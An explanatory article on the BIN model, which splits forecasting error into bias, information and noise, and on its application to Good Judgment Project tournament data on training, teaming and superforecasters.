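# The BIN model: splitting forecasting error into bias, information and noise

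## The forecasting tournaments and the three sources of error

The BIN (bias, information and noise) model is a statistical method for explaining why one group of forecasters is more accurate than another. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues introduced it in *Bias, Information, Noise* (2021) because ordinary scoring shows which group was more accurate but not why. The less accurate group may have habitually overestimated the chance of upheaval, known less, or been erratic. The cause matters in practice because training that corrects overestimation does little for forecasters who lack information.

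Two of the model's four authors, the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers of the University of Pennsylvania, had already led the Good Judgment Project (GJP). This research team recruited volunteer forecasters and won the forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015. In its early papers, the team attributed its success mostly to reduced bias and better use of information. Under the BIN model, reduced noise accounts for the largest share of that success.

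### The Brier score

GJP measured accuracy with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

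The scoring rule rewards honest forecasts. If a forecaster believes an event has probability q but reports p, their expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The report doesn't affect the second term, and the first is zero only when p equals q, so reporting any other probability worsens the expected score. Statisticians call such a rule strictly proper.

Most of GJP's papers use an older version of the Brier score that sums the squared errors across all possible answers. On a yes/no question this doubles the score, so the scale runs from 0 to 2, and a 90% forecast scores 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, kept the older version because the newer one is proper only for questions with two answers. Satopää and colleagues use the scale from 0 to 1.

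### The tournaments

In 2011 a National Academy of Sciences report on intelligence analysis urged the agencies to track the accuracy of their analysts' forecasts. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) recounts how the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the intelligence community's research agency, responded with a competition. Five university-based groups entered, each free to recruit forecasters and combine their judgments as it saw fit. IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation* programme, which sponsored the competition, sought better ways to elicit, weight and combine the judgments of many analysts.

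The four tournaments ran between September 2011 and May 2015, each lasting roughly eight to eleven months. Each year forecasters could choose among 100 to 150 questions that intelligence agencies considered relevant to national security. Topics included German and Spanish bond yields, the Syrian civil war, Arctic sea ice and Ebola. IARPA wanted this variety because it hoped to measure general forecasting skill, with as little influence as possible from specialist knowledge.

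One of the first questions, which opened on 1 September 2011, asked whether the European Union would grant Serbia candidate status by 31 December. EU leaders refused the status at their meeting of 8 and 9 December, so the question resolved as "no". Severin (2011) raised the decision in the European Parliament in *European Council's decision not to grant EU candidate country status to Serbia*. A forecast of 30% would have scored 0.09, and a forecast of 5% would have scored 0.0025. Forecasters could update their forecasts as often as they liked, and each forecast stood until it was replaced. GJP averaged the scores over the days a question was open.

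For the BIN analysis, Satopää and colleagues recoded the questions so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo, such as Serbia gaining candidacy. The recoding gives very different questions a common base rate (how often events of a given kind occur), which here is how often the status quo changed.

GJP required volunteers to have a bachelor's degree and take about two hours of psychological and political tests. The group was unrepresentative of the public, since 83% of participants in the first two years were men and almost two thirds had some postgraduate training. GJP paid everyone who answered enough questions $150 in the first year and $250 in the second, regardless of accuracy. The reward for accuracy was a place on a leader board.

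Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) reported in *Forecasting Tournaments* that GJP's best methods of combining forecasts beat the simple average of its own control group by 60% and the other teams by 40%. They attributed improvements of about 10% each to recruiting and keeping better forecasters, training them, and having them work in teams or prediction markets, and another 35% to better statistical methods of combining the forecasts. IARPA (2017) announced the release of the project's data, which includes millions of forecasts.

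### Training, teaming and tracking

GJP also ran experiments inside the competition. Their design for the first two years, described in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014), centred on three interventions.

Training was a tutorial in probabilistic reasoning that took about 45 minutes and was meant to reduce cognitive bias. It taught forecasters to start from a reference class, meaning a set of comparable past cases, and to average estimates from different sources. It also warned them against errors such as overconfidence, neglect of base rates and confirmation bias (the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes). On the Serbian question, a trained forecaster might have started with how often the EU had granted candidacy within four months to countries in a similar position, before turning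 to the news. In the first year, GJP also tested an alternative course, which taught people to imagine different futures and question their assumptions. It combined the two courses in the second year.

In the teaming condition, forecasters debated on a website in groups of up to 25, later 15. GJP hoped members would pool what they knew and catch each other's mistakes. To guard against groupthink, in which members converge on a shared view without testing it, GJP taught teams how to criticise constructively and hold each other to high standards of evidence. The comparison group worked alone. In the first year, an intermediate group also worked alone but could see how other people's forecasts were distributed.

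Tracking, named after the school practice of teaching pupils of similar ability together, put the best performers on the same teams. After the first year, GJP took the top 2% of forecasters (60 people), called them superforecasters and placed them in five elite teams of 12. It wanted to find out whether these teams would outperform ordinary ones.

GJP assigned people to training and teaming at random, so a difference between the resulting groups is good evidence that the intervention caused it. The second year's assignment was slightly messier because some people in the untrained group had taken the rival course the year before. If anything, that would make training look less effective than it was.

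GJP chose superforecasters, by contrast, for their past accuracy. A gap between them and a regular team therefore combines the effect of selection with the effect of being in an elite team, and GJP could not separate the two because it had no group of equally good forecasters left in ordinary conditions. It could test whether the superforecasters had just been lucky, since their scores should then have fallen back towards the average in the second year. Some of the experts whom Tetlock and colleagues informally surveyed expected this, but it did not happen.

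The gains were large. In the second year, for forecasts made in the middle two weeks of a question's life, untrained individuals averaged 0.39 on the scale from 0 to 2, trained individuals 0.36, trained teams 0.28 and superforecasters 0.19. Chang and colleagues followed the training experiment for all four years and found that the tutorial on probabilistic reasoning, which took less than an hour, improved individuals' scores by 10%, 12%, 6% and 7% in successive years.

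### How the project first explained its success

In 2014, Mellers and colleagues attributed the gains in accuracy to what each intervention was designed to do. They wrote that training corrected cognitive biases and that teams did better because members shared news articles and exchanged reasons. In support, they found that people who commented more within their teams tended to be more accurate, although the correlations were modest (about 0.2 in size). They compared the elite teams to a "steroid injection" of effort, since superforecasters made 7.8 predictions per question, while members of regular teams made 1.6.

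They also split the Brier score into parts. One is calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them occur. Another is resolution, which is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. Training, teaming and tracking each improved both calibration and resolution.

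In 2015, Mellers and colleagues studied 743 participants who forecast 199 events. They linked accuracy to cognitive ability, political knowledge, open-mindedness, training, teamwork, time spent deliberating and frequent updating. A second 2015 article, *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, by Mellers, Stone, Murray and others, offered four explanations for superforecasters' performance: their abilities and thinking styles, task-specific skills, motivation, and a richer working environment. It concluded that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created".

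The 2014 article noted that averaging the forecasts of people who work alone should cancel out their random errors. But it treated this canceling as a property of crowds and a possible argument against teams. Nobody had measured how much random error each forecaster's predictions contained, or whether the interventions reduced it.

### Three kinds of error in a coin game

Satopää and colleagues introduce their three components through a game. In each round a researcher tosses a fair coin twice, and forecasters give the probability that both tosses land heads. Two heads is one of four equally likely results, so the base rate is 0.25. A forecaster who knows only this should say 0.25 every time, which gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875.

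A forecaster who learns the result of the first toss before answering should forecast 0 after tails, because two heads is then impossible, and 0.5 after heads. These forecasts average 0.25, the probability of two heads before any toss. Each is 0.25 away from that average, so their variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is 0.0625.

The covariance measures how far forecasts and outcomes move together. For each round, multiply the forecast's distance from its average by the outcome's distance from the base rate, then average the products:

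- First toss tails (half of all rounds): (−0.25) × (−0.25) = 0.0625
- Two heads (a quarter): 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875
- Heads, then tails (a quarter): 0.25 × (−0.25) = −0.0625

The weighted average is 0.0625, the same as the variance. All the variation in this person's forecasts tracks what happens, so it is all information in the model's sense. The Brier score is a perfect 0 after tails and 0.25 after heads, so the expected score is 0.125.

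Bias is a systematic tendency to put probabilities too high or too low. A forecaster who also sees the first toss but wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time would say 0 after tails and 0.6 after heads, an average of 0.3 against a base rate of 0.25. After heads, the squared error is 0.16 or 0.36 with equal probability, so the expected score over all rounds is 0.13, only slightly worse than without the mistake. "Bias" has a narrower meaning here than in "cognitive bias", since Satopää and colleagues count overconfidence, one of the main targets of GJP's training, as noise.

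Noise is variation in the forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome. A forecaster might hear the results of the real first toss and an unrelated toss, and mistake the unrelated one for the second. Thinking the outcome is certain, the forecaster says 1 if both reported tosses are heads and 0 otherwise. The average is again 0.25, so there is no bias, but the variance is now 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. The two real tosses and the unrelated one can fall in eight equally likely ways. The forecaster correctly says 0 in five of them, correctly says 1 in one, and is completely wrong in two, so the covariance is (5/8)(0.0625) + (1/8)(0.5625) − (2/8)(0.1875) = 0.0625. Information is therefore the same as for the person who heard only the first toss. The remaining variance, 0.1875 − 0.0625 = 0.125, is noise. The expected Brier score is 0.25 because the forecaster is completely wrong in two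 cases out of eight.

| What the forecaster goes by | Forecasts | Average | Variance | Covariance | Expected Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The base rate alone | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| The first toss | 0 or 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.125 |
| The first toss, and a belief that heads is 60% likely | 0 or 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.075 | 0.13 |
| The first toss, and an unrelated toss taken for the second | 0 or 1 | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |

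The forecaster misled by the unrelated toss has a genuine clue but still does worse than someone who knows only the base rate. The expected Brier score equals the variance of the outcome (0.1875 here), minus the covariance between forecast and outcome, plus the amount by which the forecast's variance exceeds that covariance, plus the square of the gap between the average forecast and the base rate. For the misled forecaster, that is 0.1875 − 0.0625 + 0.125 + 0 = 0.25.

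A forecaster with no information can also score 0.25. Someone who hears only the result of an unrelated toss, and mistakes it for the first, will forecast 0 or 0.5 with no connection to the outcome, which gives a noise of 0.0625. If both forecasters learn to ignore the irrelevant toss, the one with a real clue improves to 0.125, while the other improves only to 0.1875.

In the biased forecaster's row, the variance exceeds the covariance by 0.015. This looks like noise, although the forecaster has not mistaken an irrelevant toss for a relevant one. Bias and noise cannot be cleanly separated on a scale that stops at 0 and 1, so the full model measures them on a scale without limits.

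The game also shows why calibration and resolution were not enough to identify what GJP's interventions had done. Two heads come up only half the time when the forecaster misled by the unrelated toss says 1, and one time in six when this forecaster says 0, so calibration is poor. Resolution is also worse than for someone who goes by the first toss alone, who separates rounds with no chance of two heads from rounds with an even chance. An intervention that removed only this noise would have improved both measures, as all three of GJP's interventions did.

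## How the model separates the three, and whether it can be trusted

In the full model, bias, information and noise are properties of how people read evidence. Satopää and colleagues imagine a universe of signals that bear on an event. Some raise its chances, others lower them, and many will appear only later. The signals add up to a hidden number, Z*, and the event happens if Z* is above zero.

Z* follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ* and variance 1. The base rate is Φ(μ*), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. A mean of 0 gives a base rate of 50%, and a mean of −0.8 gives about 21%. Satopää and colleagues chose the normal distribution mainly because it keeps the mathematics manageable, though sums of many independent signals also tend towards it.

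A forecaster sees only some of the relevant signals and takes some irrelevant ones for relevant. The result is the forecaster's interpretation, Z, a second hidden number for how strongly the evidence, as that person reads it, points to the event. Z is also normal, and three quantities describe its relation to Z*:

- **Bias** is μ = E[Z] − E[Z*], the difference between the two averages. It can be positive or negative.
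- **Information** is γ = Cov(Z, Z*), the extent to which the interpretation moves with what decides the outcome. It runs from 0 (knowing nothing) to 1 (knowing everything).
- **Noise** is δ = Var(Z) − Cov(Z, Z*), the variation left over. It runs from 0 upwards without limit.

If the base rate is 21%, a group with a bias of 0.5 forecasts as if it were 38%. According to the documentation for BINtools, the software package that implements the model, a group with a noise of 1 uses as many irrelevant signals as there are relevant signals in the universe, which is a very high level. On this scale, extra noise widens the spread of interpretations without shifting their average, and extra bias does the reverse, so their effects are distinct, unlike in the coin game.

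The forecaster then states the probability p = Φ(Z/√(1−γ)). The formula treats Z as the total of the signals seen so far. The unseen signals add an amount with mean zero and variance 1 − γ, and the event happens if the final total is above zero.

For a forecaster with γ = 0.36, √(1−γ) = 0.8. If the evidence adds up to Z = −0.4, the forecast is Φ(−0.5), or about 0.31. If a groundless rumour then adds 0.8 to the total, Z becomes 0.4 and the forecast rises to Φ(0.5), or about 0.69. If the event does not happen, the rumour has raised the Brier score from about 0.10 to 0.48.

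### The assumption that makes the split possible

Researchers observe only the stated probabilities and the outcomes, not Z or Z*. From these they measure the average forecast, the spread of the forecasts and how strongly the forecasts are linked to the outcomes, and they use those three quantities to estimate bias, information and noise. This works only if forecasters do not know about their own bias and noise.

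Suppose a forecaster has γ = 0.4 and δ = 0.4 and knows it. Half of the variance in Z is noise, so the best response is to halve every movement in Z. The variance then falls from 0.8 to 0.2, and what remains is all information. These forecasts have exactly the same distribution as those of someone with no noise and γ = 0.2 (in general, γ²/(γ + δ)), so the two forecasters can't be told apart however much data is available.

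Satopää and colleagues therefore assume that each forecaster believes μ = 0 and δ = 0. They argue that someone who wants a low Brier score will remove any error they know about, so any remaining error must be unknown to them. This seems reasonable for people who care only about their score, but less so for people competing for a place on a leaderboard, who may knowingly exaggerate in the hope of coming first.

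The assumption also affects what "information" means. If the forecaster in the example starts out unaware of the noise and then learns to discount it, the model's estimate of information (γ) falls from 0.4 to 0.2, and its estimate of noise (δ) falls from 0.4 to 0. The information estimate falls even though the forecaster still reads the same sources and now forecasts better. This happens because the model estimates the information reflected in the forecasts, which can differ from what the forecaster has seen.

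### Estimating two groups together

Satopää and colleagues also simplify the model by treating the forecasters within a group as exchangeable, which means that individuals can read a question differently but share the same expected bias, information and noise. Giving each forecaster separate values would require a consistent account of who knows what. For example, two forecasters who each hold more than half of all the information must have some in common. Enforcing such constraints across a large group is a hard mathematical problem that nobody has solved for this model.

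The model also assumes that questions are independent. Once the group's parameters are known, its forecasts about bond yields don't help predict its forecasts about Syria. The base rate and the three components are assumed to be the same for every question, so the estimates are averages over people and questions.

The Bayesian estimation starts from a flat prior, which treats all parameter values as equally plausible, and updates it on the data. The model has ten parameters: the mean of Z*, three components for each of the two groups, and three covariances for how similar the interpretations are within and between groups. A sampling algorithm produces 2,000 usable draws, each with a value for all ten parameters. The share of draws in which the trained group has less noise than the other group is the posterior probability that training reduced noise (its probability under the model, given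 the data).

A forecast of exactly 0 or 1 corresponds to an infinite Z, so Satopää and colleagues replaced these forecasts with 0.0001 and 0.9999. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up on methods of combining forecasts, used 0.01 and 0.99. The choice hardly affects the Brier score, but on the model's scale the distance from 0.01 to 0.0001 is greater than the distance from 0.5 to 0.9. Estimates of noise therefore depend to some extent on how researchers handle forecasts of 0 and 1.

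### Dividing the credit

The parameters alone do not show how much each component contributed to a gain in accuracy. One way to measure this is to start with the less accurate group, change one component at a time to the other group's value, and record how far the expected Brier score falls, but the results depend on the order in which the components are changed.

Satopää and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which the base rate is 50% and neither group is biased. The control group has no information and infinite noise, so its forecasts jump between 0 and 1 at random and its expected score is 0.5. The treatment group has full information and no noise, so it scores 0. If the control group gets full information first, its expected score stays at 0.5 because the noise still makes its forecasts random. If the noise is removed first, the group forecasts 50% every time and scores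 0.25, and adding full information then lowers the score to 0.

| Order of changes | Expected Brier score | Credit to information | Credit to noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information, then noise | 0.5 → 0.5 → 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Noise, then information | 0.5 → 0.25 → 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average of the two | | 1/8 | 3/8 |

The averages are Shapley values, which cooperative game theory uses to divide a team's winnings among its members. Three components can be changed in six orders, and each order counts equally in the average. The shares always add up to the whole change in expected score, but they are a convention for dividing a joint effect. Information gets an eighth of a point here even though supplying it alone would not have improved the score, so a manager who can change only one thing should also look at the one-step effects.

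The older split into calibration and resolution, which the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973, needs no hidden variables. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a paper on testing AI forecasters, gives the formula. When forecasts are sorted into bins, the Brier score equals the miscalibration within bins, minus the resolution between them, plus the variance of the outcomes. This holds for any set of forecasts, apart from a small error from binning. For the coin-game player misled by an unrelated toss, the sum is 0.083 − 0.021 + 0.1875 = 0.25, and without the noise it would be 0 − 0.0625 + 0.1875 = 0.125. The BIN model traces the difference to noise alone and attaches a probability to it, but it requires assumptions that Murphy's arithmetic doesn't.

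### What counts as noise

Since δ is whatever variation does not move with the outcome, it takes in more than random slips.

Satopää and colleagues discuss overconfidence themselves, and they class it as noise because random noise makes forecasts too extreme. With a base rate of 50%, γ = 0.4 and δ = 0.4, a forecaster who is unaware of the noise and whose interpretation is 0.6 will say 78%, but such events happen only 63% of the time. On a calibration plot, which sets stated probabilities against actual frequencies, noise tilts the line that the points form, while bias moves the points up or down.

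But people can be overconfident without being random. The formula for p assumes that forecasters know how much they are missing, since it contains 1 − γ. Suppose a forecaster with γ = 0.36, no noise and a base rate of 50% treats the variance of the unseen signals as 0.25, when it is 0.64. This person says 79% whenever the evidence supports 69%. The formulas imply that the model would estimate the forecaster's information at 0.51 and noise at 0.21. A course that cured the overconfidence would then appear to reduce both, even though the forecaster had no noise to begin with and still has the same information.

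Underconfidence is harder to fit into the model. The 2022 paper by Satopää and colleagues also classes it as noise, produced by irrelevant signals that run against the relevant ones. But if a forecaster simply shrinks every judgment towards 50%, the variance of those judgments is smaller than the covariance. This makes δ negative, and the 2021 model does not allow negative values.

Lasting differences between individuals also count as noise (δ), because each group has only one bias parameter. If half the members always read the evidence 0.3 too high and the other half 0.3 too low, the group's bias is zero and its noise rises by 0.3² = 0.09, even though each member has a stable bias in the everyday sense.

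The model also counts errors as noise when they change direction between questions. Suppose everyone in a group overrates the chance of coups by 0.5 and underrates the chance of treaties by 0.5, and the two kinds of question are equally common and have the same base rate. The errors cancel in the average, so they add nothing to bias and 0.25 to noise. If the members agree perfectly, averaging their forecasts would remove none of this noise.

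This differs from the best-known use of the word "noise". In *Noise* (2021), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use it to mean unwanted variability in judgments of the same problem. In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Sibony gave the example of two doctors who give different diagnoses, at least one of whom must be wrong. Kahneman (2022) explained in an email to researchers who had reviewed the book that the definition was meant for systems in which individuals speak for an organisation and should speak with one voice.

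Both definitions count lasting differences between people's average judgments as noise. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*, an outline of the book's argument, describes a tough judge and a lenient one sentencing the same ten defendants, and counts the gap between their average sentences as noise. The definitions differ on how to treat errors that everyone shares, and differences that arise because each person knows something the other doesn't.

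| Source of variation | In the BIN model | For Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One person always goes higher than another | Noise | Noise |
| Everyone goes too high on some questions and too low on others | Noise | Not noise, since nobody disagrees |
| Everyone is equally overconfident | Noise, with some apparent information | Not noise, since nobody disagrees |
| People disagree because they hold different genuine clues | Information | Noise, if they were supposed to agree |

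An organisation therefore needs many outcomes to learn its analysts' δ. Measuring how much they disagree about one case is not enough.

### Tests of the method

Satopää and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data, for which they knew the true values. They generated 1,000 data sets of 100 questions each, varying the treatment group's bias, information and noise, and compared the estimates with the true values. The root-mean-square error (the typical size of an error) was always below 0.14 and in most cases well below 0.05. An error of 0.14 would matter little for noise, which ranged up to 2 in this test, but would be serious for information, which ranged only from 0.01 to 0.3.

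The documentation for BINtools contains a smaller example, with 300 questions and 100 forecasters in each group. The true noise levels were 0.1 and 0.3, and the estimates were 0.12 and 0.31. The estimates of bias and information were almost exactly right. The estimates of covariance within the groups were less accurate. The true value for the treatment group was 0.2, which fell outside the 95% interval of 0.13 to 0.17. These covariances describe how much evidence or error the forecasters in a group share. They are secondary when comparing two groups, but they matter when estimating how much of the noise would cancel in a crowd.

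Because the model generated these data, success shows that the estimation works when the model's assumptions hold. Satopää and colleagues also tried data that violated those assumptions, with outcomes that depended on one another and hidden variables that had more extreme values than a normal distribution produces. They report that the estimates stayed reasonably accurate.

To test independence in the real tournament data, they correlated forecasts on one question with forecasts on another, using more than 1,200 pairs of questions in each experimental condition. The correlations averaged 0.12, and 97% were within the range shown to be safe in the simulations. This is reassuring about the forecasts, but it does not directly test whether the outcomes were independent. The main argument for that is the variety of the questions. Lasting differences between individuals would also produce a small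 positive correlation, since people who forecast high on one question would tend to forecast high on the next.

Next they compared the full model with three simplified versions on tournament data that had not been used for fitting. Leaving out noise or bias made the predictions worse, while leaving out differences in information made little difference. So the forecasts contain a good deal of variation that information cannot explain. The comparison cannot show that this variation is random, because consistent overconfidence would require a noise parameter just as random error would.

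An earlier analysis of GJP forecasts emphasised information over noise. In *Partial Information Framework*, Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2015) assumed that each forecast was the correct probability given the evidence the person used. Under this assumption, variance always equals covariance with the outcome, and δ is zero. Combining forecasts this way worked better than methods that treat disagreement as measurement error, so they concluded that differences in information were the more important source of disagreement. But they only compared models that allow information and no error with models that allow error and no information. The BIN model allows both, so it gives a more informative test of whether noise is needed.

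The most direct test was a laboratory pilot study. People forecast the moves of bots in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. A control group saw a limited record of earlier rounds. A second group saw about twice as many rounds, which should add information. For a third, the researchers changed three moves at random, in either direction between cooperation and defection, which should add noise. For a fourth, they changed moves only from cooperation to defection, which should add bias. Satopää and colleagues report that the posterior probabilities reflected each manipulation.

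### How far the tests answer the critics

The business website Commoncog published an article about the paper, *Reduce Noise, Not Cognitive Biases*. In its forum thread, the article's author warned that the three components are "statistical artefacts" and may not match real bias, information or noise. He quoted a reader's complaint that the researchers assume their model is correct and then use it to deduce something they cannot measure. He also objected that they had tried it only on old tournament data, where they might find what they were looking for. He put his confidence in the result at 0.75.

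The objection about data was overstated even then, because the prisoner's dilemma pilot used new forecasts. The pilot also came close to what the author asked for, a prediction from the model that an experiment could confirm. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) later applied the model to more new data, language models' forecasts on 965 questions drawn from the news. Satopää and Tetlock co-wrote that paper, so it was not an independent test.

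That application also shows roughly how precise the method is. The three components add up to the improvement implied by the fitted model, which can differ from the improvement in the actual scores. One trained version of the language model had a Brier score 11.2% lower than the original's, but its components added up to about 10%. Another version's noise contribution was +1.1% of the original score when Turtel and colleagues used one forecast per question and −0.4% when they pooled five. Contributions of about a percentage point are too small to interpret, even in sign.

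The complaint about hidden quantities is harder to answer. The pilot shows that the estimates move in the right direction when someone corrupts the evidence in a known way. But it did not vary overconfidence, lasting individual differences or errors shared by a whole group, any of which can produce the same δ. Satopää and colleagues acknowledge a related danger, that the noise term may absorb systematic effects the model leaves out. If the model fit a treatment group better than its control group, the treatment would seem to reduce noise even if it had not. They consider this implausible because the method behaved well across several treatments and many artificial data sets. The evidence supports reading a fall in δ as a fall in error unrelated to outcomes, but we would need an experiment that varies the possible causes of that error separately to find out whether it was random.

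## What the model found in the tournament data

Satopää and colleagues applied the model to yes/no questions that were open for at most 180 days, recoded so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo. Their main analysis uses each person's latest forecast as of 30 days before the question resolved, when the outcome was still uncertain. They made two comparisons each for training, teaming and tracking. In each comparison, both groups answered the same set of 87 to 191 questions, and each group's median number of forecasts per question was between 52 and 116.

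The table gives the actual Brier scores and the contribution of each component, as a percentage of the less accurate group's expected score.

| Comparison | Questions | Brier score | Less bias | More information | Less noise | Noise as share of the gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training: individuals without and with it | 191 | 0.21 → 0.19 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% | 89% |
| Training: teams without and with it | 87 | 0.18 → 0.16 | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% | 82% |
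| Teaming: untrained individuals and teams | 87 | 0.22 → 0.18 | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% | 59% |
| Teaming: trained individuals and teams | 191 | 0.19 → 0.14 | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% | 45% |
| Tracking: trained teams and superforecasters | 140 | 0.14 → 0.08 | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% | 51% |
| Tracking: untrained individuals and superforecasters | 140 | 0.19 → 0.08 | 15.0% | 8.1% | 23.5% | 50% |

The expected scores come from the fitted model and are worse than the actual scores. For the last row, the published estimates imply scores of about 0.245 for untrained individuals and 0.13 for superforecasters, but the actual scores were 0.19 and 0.08. The model's estimate of the gap between the groups is about right, and is more accurate than its estimate of either group's score. The gap is 58% of the untrained individuals' actual score but only 47% of their expected score, because the expected score is higher.

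### Is it mostly noise?

Noise reduction makes the largest contribution in all six rows, and the posterior probability that noise fell is almost 1 in each. It accounts for almost all of the effect of training, about half of the effect of tracking, and 45% of the effect of teaming trained forecasters, where bias reduction accounts for another third.

Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, summarised the result as noise reduction accounting for over 50% of the gain from all three interventions. This is true of each intervention when its two comparisons are averaged, though the averages for teaming and tracking only just pass 50%. The six comparisons are not fully independent, because untrained individuals appear in three of them and superforecasters in two. The consistent pattern is therefore weaker evidence than six separate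 experiments would provide.

The underlying estimates show how far each component moved.

| Comparison | Bias | Probability that bias fell | Information | Probability that information rose | Noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training individuals | 0.46 → 0.45 | 0.86 | 0.34 → 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.70 |
| Training teams | 0.42 → 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.29 → 0.35 | 0.97 | 0.80 → 0.51 |
| Teaming, untrained | 0.51 → 0.44 | 0.99 | 0.21 → 0.32 | 1.00 | 1.07 → 0.74 |
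| Teaming, trained | 0.42 → 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 → 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.77 → 0.54 |
| Trained teams and superforecasters | 0.22 → −0.09 | 0.73 | 0.44 → 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.65 → 0.28 |
| Untrained individuals and superforecasters | 0.36 → −0.09 | 0.90 | 0.32 → 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.02 → 0.28 |

Estimates for the same group differ between rows because the questions differ, so the rows can't be chained together.

Most groups expected too much change. The status quo changed on about 19% of the questions, but untrained individuals forecast as if the rate were about 33%. Trained individuals did the same, although their tutorial included advice to start from base rates.

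### Did tracking reduce bias?

Satopää and colleagues write that only teaming reduced bias, but they also write that tracking improved accuracy through all three components. Bias accounts for 10.0% and 15.0% of the expected score in the two tracking comparisons, more than it does for teaming.

The first statement is about the probability that a group's bias moved closer to zero, which is 0.99 or higher for teaming and 0.73 and 0.90 for tracking. The second is about the average estimate of how much the change in bias improved the score, and that estimate can be large even when the effect is uncertain.

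The uncertainty comes mainly from the base rate. With 140 questions, the 95% interval for the base rate runs from about 13% to 28%. Regular trained teams forecast as if it were 27%, and superforecasters as if it were 18%. If the true rate is 13%, the superforecasters were less biased, but if it is 28%, the regular teams were. Comparisons between individuals and teams avoid this problem because both groups forecast well above any plausible base rate, and the teams were closer.

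The bias contribution to the score is large because noise pulls a group's average forecast towards 50%, and leaning slightly low offsets some of that pull. With a base rate of 20%, an unbiased group with as much noise as the regular teams would give an average forecast of about 26%. If the regular teams kept their own noise and information, removing their bias would lower their expected score from 0.196 to 0.178, and giving them the superforecasters' bias of −0.09 would lower it to 0.173. The bias contribution therefore reflects the whole drop from 0.22 to −0.09, while the probability of 0.73 concerns only which of the two is nearer zero.

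It is therefore fairly safe to say that superforecasters gave change a lower probability than regular teams did, and that this helped their scores. They were probably less biased, but this has not been established.

### From 60 days to one day before resolution

Satopää and colleagues repeated the analysis for each of the last 60 days before resolution. The gains from all three interventions shrink as resolution approaches, and the mix of components changes too.

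Noise was the main component of the difference between trained and untrained teams at every horizon, and its effect was larger in the second month before resolution than in the final month. Bias also contributed more at longer horizons, while the contribution of information hardly changed.

Noise reduction accounted for almost half of the gain from teaming at every horizon. Bias reduction mattered more early on, and information mattered more towards the end. Satopää and colleagues suggest that teams can use the information that becomes available over time. This fits GJP's earlier account of news-sharing in teams, but the model cannot show that sharing caused the gain.

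Sixty days before a question resolved, superforecasters had less noise and less bias than regular trained teams, but only a small advantage in information. As resolution approached, their advantage in information grew and their advantage in bias disappeared. From about ten days before resolution, they were more biased than the regular teams. Both groups' average forecasts had started above the base rate, but the superforecasters' average fell below it.

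Satopää and colleagues suspect that the superforecasters were trying too hard to win. Suppose someone believes an event has a 5% chance but reports 0.5%. If the event does not happen, their Brier score is 0.000025 instead of 0.0025. These small advantages add up over many questions and may be enough to put the forecaster first. If the event does happen, their score is 0.99 instead of 0.90, but this is rare enough that exaggerating raises the expected score only from 0.0475 to 0.0495.

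As evidence, the researchers looked at events to which superforecasters gave an average probability below 5% five days before resolution. About 1% of these happened, compared with none for trained teams. But with about 140 questions, 1% is only one or two events, and that rate is not too high for forecasts that are merely below 5%. The researchers acknowledge that they can't be sure of the explanation.

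If they are right, the late forecasts also violate the model's assumption that people report the probability they believe. The size of the late bias may also depend on how the data were handled, since a few premature zeros can lower the group's average a lot on the model's scale.

### Why noise fell

In its earlier publications, GJP had emphasised how well superforecasters picked up subtle clues. Satopää and colleagues conclude that superforecasters succeeded more by suppressing error than by interpreting the news unusually well, and that "discipline may matter more than creativity".

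The superforecasters' information was 0.60, nearly double the 0.32 of untrained individuals. This accounts for little of their advantage, though, because information helps a noisy forecaster less. People who know more make more extreme forecasts, which also amplifies their noise. If untrained individuals had the superforecasters' information but kept their own bias and noise, their expected score would improve only from 0.245 to 0.229. With the superforecasters' bias alone it would be 0.204, and with their noise alone it would be 0.185. So the ranking of the components doesn't depend on using Shapley values. But the ranking applies to untrained people, and someone who already had little noise would gain more from better information.

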